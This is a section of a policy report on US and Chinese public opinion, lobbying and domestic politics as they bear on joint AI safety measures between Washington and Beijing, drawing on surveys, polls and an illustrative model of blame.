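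Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. They will have limited time for AI because they also have to finish a deal on tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A wider agreement there is unlikely because the United States is the host and, as Stan reports, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

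## Public opinion and domestic politics

A president who wanted to offer Beijing a bigger concession, such as a limit on training runs, would have to defend it at home. Premise 5 is that leaders can win support for joint measures from voters, legislators and companies. The evidence for this is much stronger for voters than for legislators or companies.

### An experiment from 2018

The most direct test dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University, and published the results in 2019. They told all the respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China (GovAI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*), then randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and each of the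 others read a short message (full texts in GovAI, *Appendix B*).

The nationalist message said some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race warning said both countries might rush to use military systems they did not understand, which could lead to cyber and nuclear escalation. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three". The common-humanity message repeated this warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a catastrophe but also hoped that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

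Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, for example through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
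|---|---|---|
| None | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Arms-race warning | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the arms-race warning had a measurable effect, and only on answers about military investment. GovAI puts the fall in agreement at 27 percent, which makes it sound larger than it was. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. The 27 percent seems to refer to the drop in the average score, on a scale from −2 to 2, from about 0.6 to a little over 0.4. No message clearly changed support for cooperation, and the nationalist message did not raise support for military investment.

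Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exact opposites), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Most of the public did not see these as rival policies, though politicians often present them that way.

The experiment is only weak evidence about the effects of a hazard message. With groups of this size, a change of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, so the survey may have missed a modest effect on cooperation. With three messages and two statements, there was also roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant even if no message had any effect. Oddly, the common-humanity message had no effect on military investment even though it contained the same warning, perhaps because Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled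 the warning out.

The survey can't show what Americans think before anyone mentions an arms race, because even the respondents who were given no message had just read about one. Respondents also hadn't just heard that China had nearly matched the best American models, which is when a president would need their support.

### Newer experiments

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Each person chose between pairs of invented policies. The researchers randomly varied whether the policies put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so that they could measure how much each feature mattered.

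Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. In the five countries other than the United States and China, people preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

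Support for AI safety therefore does not necessarily mean support for joint measures. Americans and Chinese may both want safer AI but still want their own governments to handle it. The experiment also did not tell people that safety might cause their country to lose its lead, so it did not test the choice a government would face after a foreign breakthrough.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment in which researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was strongest among men and university graduates, and the researchers think nationalism probably explains it. If so, American pressure on Chinese companies may slightly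 increase their supply of data.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 percent rated their country's leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 for importance. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43 percent considered it extremely or very important in June 2026. The lower figure probably doesn't reflect a collapse in how much Americans value AI leadership, because a 6 out of 10 is closer to "somewhat important" than to "very important". Another 34 percent told Pew that leadership was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent.

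*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll that, unlike the previous two questions, asked people to weigh the American lead against stricter AI rules. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, a majority had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

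In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, a plurality agreed that Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. But TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority doubted that the United States should race ahead without domestic rules to compete with China.

| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
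|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | The importance of the lead, at no cost | 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | The importance of the lead, at no cost | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules against a possible loss of the lead | Most chose stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | A Chinese Communist Party lead against rapid American development, as risks | More feared the Chinese lead |

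The majority answers to these questions are consistent with each other. A voter can fear a Chinese lead more than fast American development and still want rules for both. The phrase "Chinese Communist Party" probably makes that fear stronger.

Sponsors also choose questions that are likely to help them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American technological leadership. The poll's sponsor was a coalition of creative organisations whose members' jobs depend partly on copyright. America's New Majority Project is unusually open about its purpose. It advises readers that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions on AI, but admits that people who want rapid development are still a minority.

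Polls from opposite camps agree that most Americans want rules for AI and that most also want their country to lead. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 percent of respondents in the same RAND survey rated oversight of the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10. In that survey, 72 percent gave leadership a similar rating, so at least half of respondents valued both.

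The public disagrees more about who should be in charge of advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate it, and the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who picked an option chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A president is therefore likely to lose some support for international oversight just after a Chinese breakthrough, when that worry is greatest.

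Opinion also varies by party and age. Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. The gap between people over 65 and those under 30 was larger, at 56 to 26 percent. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. This was three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so the news that America had lost its lead would have confirmed what many people already believed.

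#### What voters might accept from Beijing

Most of these questions are about domestic rules, but joint measures need voters to accept dealing with China. Attitudes to China have softened. Responsible Statecraft's *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation with China and 44 percent limiting its power. This is an opinion piece from the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which argues against confrontation, but groups with other aims have found similar results. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026), from the centrist think tank Third Way, found fewer voters calling China an enemy than in 2023. Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which only 23 percent wanted to ban Chinese researchers from American institutions.

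This goodwill has limits. Responsible Statecraft reports that 61 percent of Americans still view China unfavourably, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most people sceptical of sharing technology with it. The public would therefore accept an incident channel more readily than an exchange of testing methods. Support for a cut in American computing power would be harder still to win, and a general wish for better relations is poor evidence that voters would accept one.

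Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) shows how easily the shared-hazard and competitive framings combine. The firm found that one argument for safety rules appealed to men and women of both ideologies. The argument starts with present troubles such as lost jobs and harm to children, then turns to the Hugging Face incident, and ends with a warning of catastrophe. Its proposed remedies include government tests, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls. A campaign could win with this argument and make American models safer without securing any agreement with China.

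Voters are unlikely to stop a president from pursuing modest joint measures, or to demand them. One poll cited by Responsible Statecraft found that only 3 percent of Americans worry about competition with China in their daily lives. Politicians, officials and companies have more influence on a subject that few voters think about.

### Making AI a matter of survival

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term securitization for presenting an issue as an emergency. A person with authority declares that something valuable, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim, which allows the leader to take measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or suspending ordinary rules. They did not ask whether the threat was real. They were generally wary of securitization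 because it shuts down debate, and they usually preferred to return an issue to ordinary politics.

Some technology leaders describe AI development as a race against China. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the president that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If the nation's survival is at stake, a law that delays a model by three months looks reckless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result as a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every government praises responsible AI and then postpones or weakens the rules that would require it.

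People can securitize a hazard in the same way. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a statement by leading Chinese and Western scientists that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The scientists wanted red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. This version is better suited to cooperation because it presents the danger as one to all of humanity, including the rival.

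But describing AI as a threat to human survival carries risks. A government that believes AI could end humanity might feel entitled to seize its country's AI laboratories, hide their work or attack a careless rival's data centre. The deterrence by sabotage that Wang and his co-authors proposed depends partly on such fears. Survival language can also make inspection harder, because officials share less about anything they consider vital to national security. This may help explain why Washington and Beijing made their progress in 2026 during trade negotiations, where officials are used to bargaining.

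### Who gains from the race

Transformer traces how American technology companies have used the race with China to ask for money and lighter rules. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and the data company Palantir, which had both warned about China, won large military contracts. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen's investment firm paid for their website. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules.

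Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund in 2025 that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that might help China overtake the United States. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

This is good evidence that companies profit from the story of an AI race with China, but they could profit from it even if it were true. Transformer accepts that some who tell it are true believers with legitimate concerns. Evidence of Chinese military use of AI supports some of those concerns, and officials with nothing to sell share them. Companies that believe in the race also disagree about what it requires. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic wants tighter controls. Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since Nvidia earns money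 from chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so their lobbying doesn't show who is sincere.

Critics of the AI race also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Leading AI companies could also benefit from warnings about danger if the warnings led to rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

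Lobbying matters more on this issue than it would on one voters cared deeply about. A legislator who supports joint testing would please a majority of voters, but they will probably have forgotten it by election day, while the few donors it annoys will remember. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Politicians and officials mostly meet people from these groups.

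### The debate inside China

Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections, but they must still consider officials, companies and public nationalism. AI is more popular in China than in the United States. In an Edelman survey reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54 percent of people in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States. In *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), 80 percent of 1,028 students at Beijing's two leading universities thought AI would do more good than harm. A Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI would therefore be restricting a popular technology.

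Chinese attitudes to the United States are mixed. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz et al., 2025) found that only 17 percent of people saw the country as a friend, yet a majority wanted a combination of cooperation and containment. Respondents to CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) believed Washington was trying to hold China back, but they still supported economic cooperation. The Chinese and American publics both seem able to distrust the other country and still want to deal with it.

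Lawfare warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI in such surveys at face value, because people there do not form their views in an open information environment. The state treats AI as a strategic technology, and someone who doubts official policy may not say so to a pollster.

Chinese experts have more room to voice concern. Wasil and Durgin found Chinese scientists who worried in public about AI that improves itself or escapes human control, and a technical standard that urged caution about models able to deceive people or copy themselves. But they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection isn't evidence of how common such views are. They describe the scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority, and they had no access to private discussions. The technical standard also lists threats to socialist values among the main security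 risks. Beijing's idea of safe AI therefore includes censorship, which American negotiators could not endorse.

Chinese critics of the AI race make some of the same arguments as American ones. An essay on the website of CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that the race puts speed first and makes sharing information politically risky. The law scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in East View Press' *AI for Good*, complains that governments' "abuse of the concept of security" has damaged trust. Both arguments suit Beijing's position, since American controls hurt Chinese companies. Neither is evidence that Chinese officials would restrain their own programmes.

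American rhetoric seems to affect this debate. Transformer reports that at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the Action Plan's opening words about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is plausible, because a Chinese official who proposes restraint has to explain why China should slow down when Washington says it intends to dominate.

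### Blame for falling behind

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on AI at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, but by September he was proposing an incident alert system to Chinese officials. He had more political freedom to do so than Sanders because few people could accuse him of being soft on Beijing.

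A hawkish record gives a leader only limited protection against accusations of weakness. According to Responsible Statecraft, many Democrats in Congress attack Trump for his lack of enthusiasm for confronting China. Whichever party is out of power has a reason to call almost any agreement weak.

A leader who cooperates is also unlikely to get credit if a joint limit prevents an accident, because voters won't know that it did. But if China releases a better model a year later, voters will see it, and opponents can point out that the president signed the limit.

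Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an AI disaster would harm the country by 1,000 points and being overtaken by China would harm it by 100. An agreement on a joint limit would cut the chance of a disaster from 4 to 2 percent but raise the chance of being overtaken from 10 to 20 percent. The president would take 100 points of blame for a disaster. Being overtaken would bring the president 20 points of blame without the agreement and 60 with it.

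| | No limit | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the country | 40 + 10 = 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Expected blame for the president | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 12 = 14 |

The limit makes the country safer but more than doubles the president's expected blame. A president who thought mainly about the next election would refuse it, and Beijing, knowing this, would have less reason to trust an American offer. An incident channel barely changes the chance of being overtaken, so it carries little of this political risk. That may be one reason the agreements so far have been modest.

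After Sputnik, Kennedy campaigned on a supposed missile gap while Eisenhower was negotiating a test ban. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he did not publish them. Kennedy narrowly beat Eisenhower's vice-president, Richard Nixon, though for many reasons besides missiles. A president who signs an AI agreement would also need public evidence of what the rival's models can do. That evidence is hard to provide while the American testing centre publishes no research.
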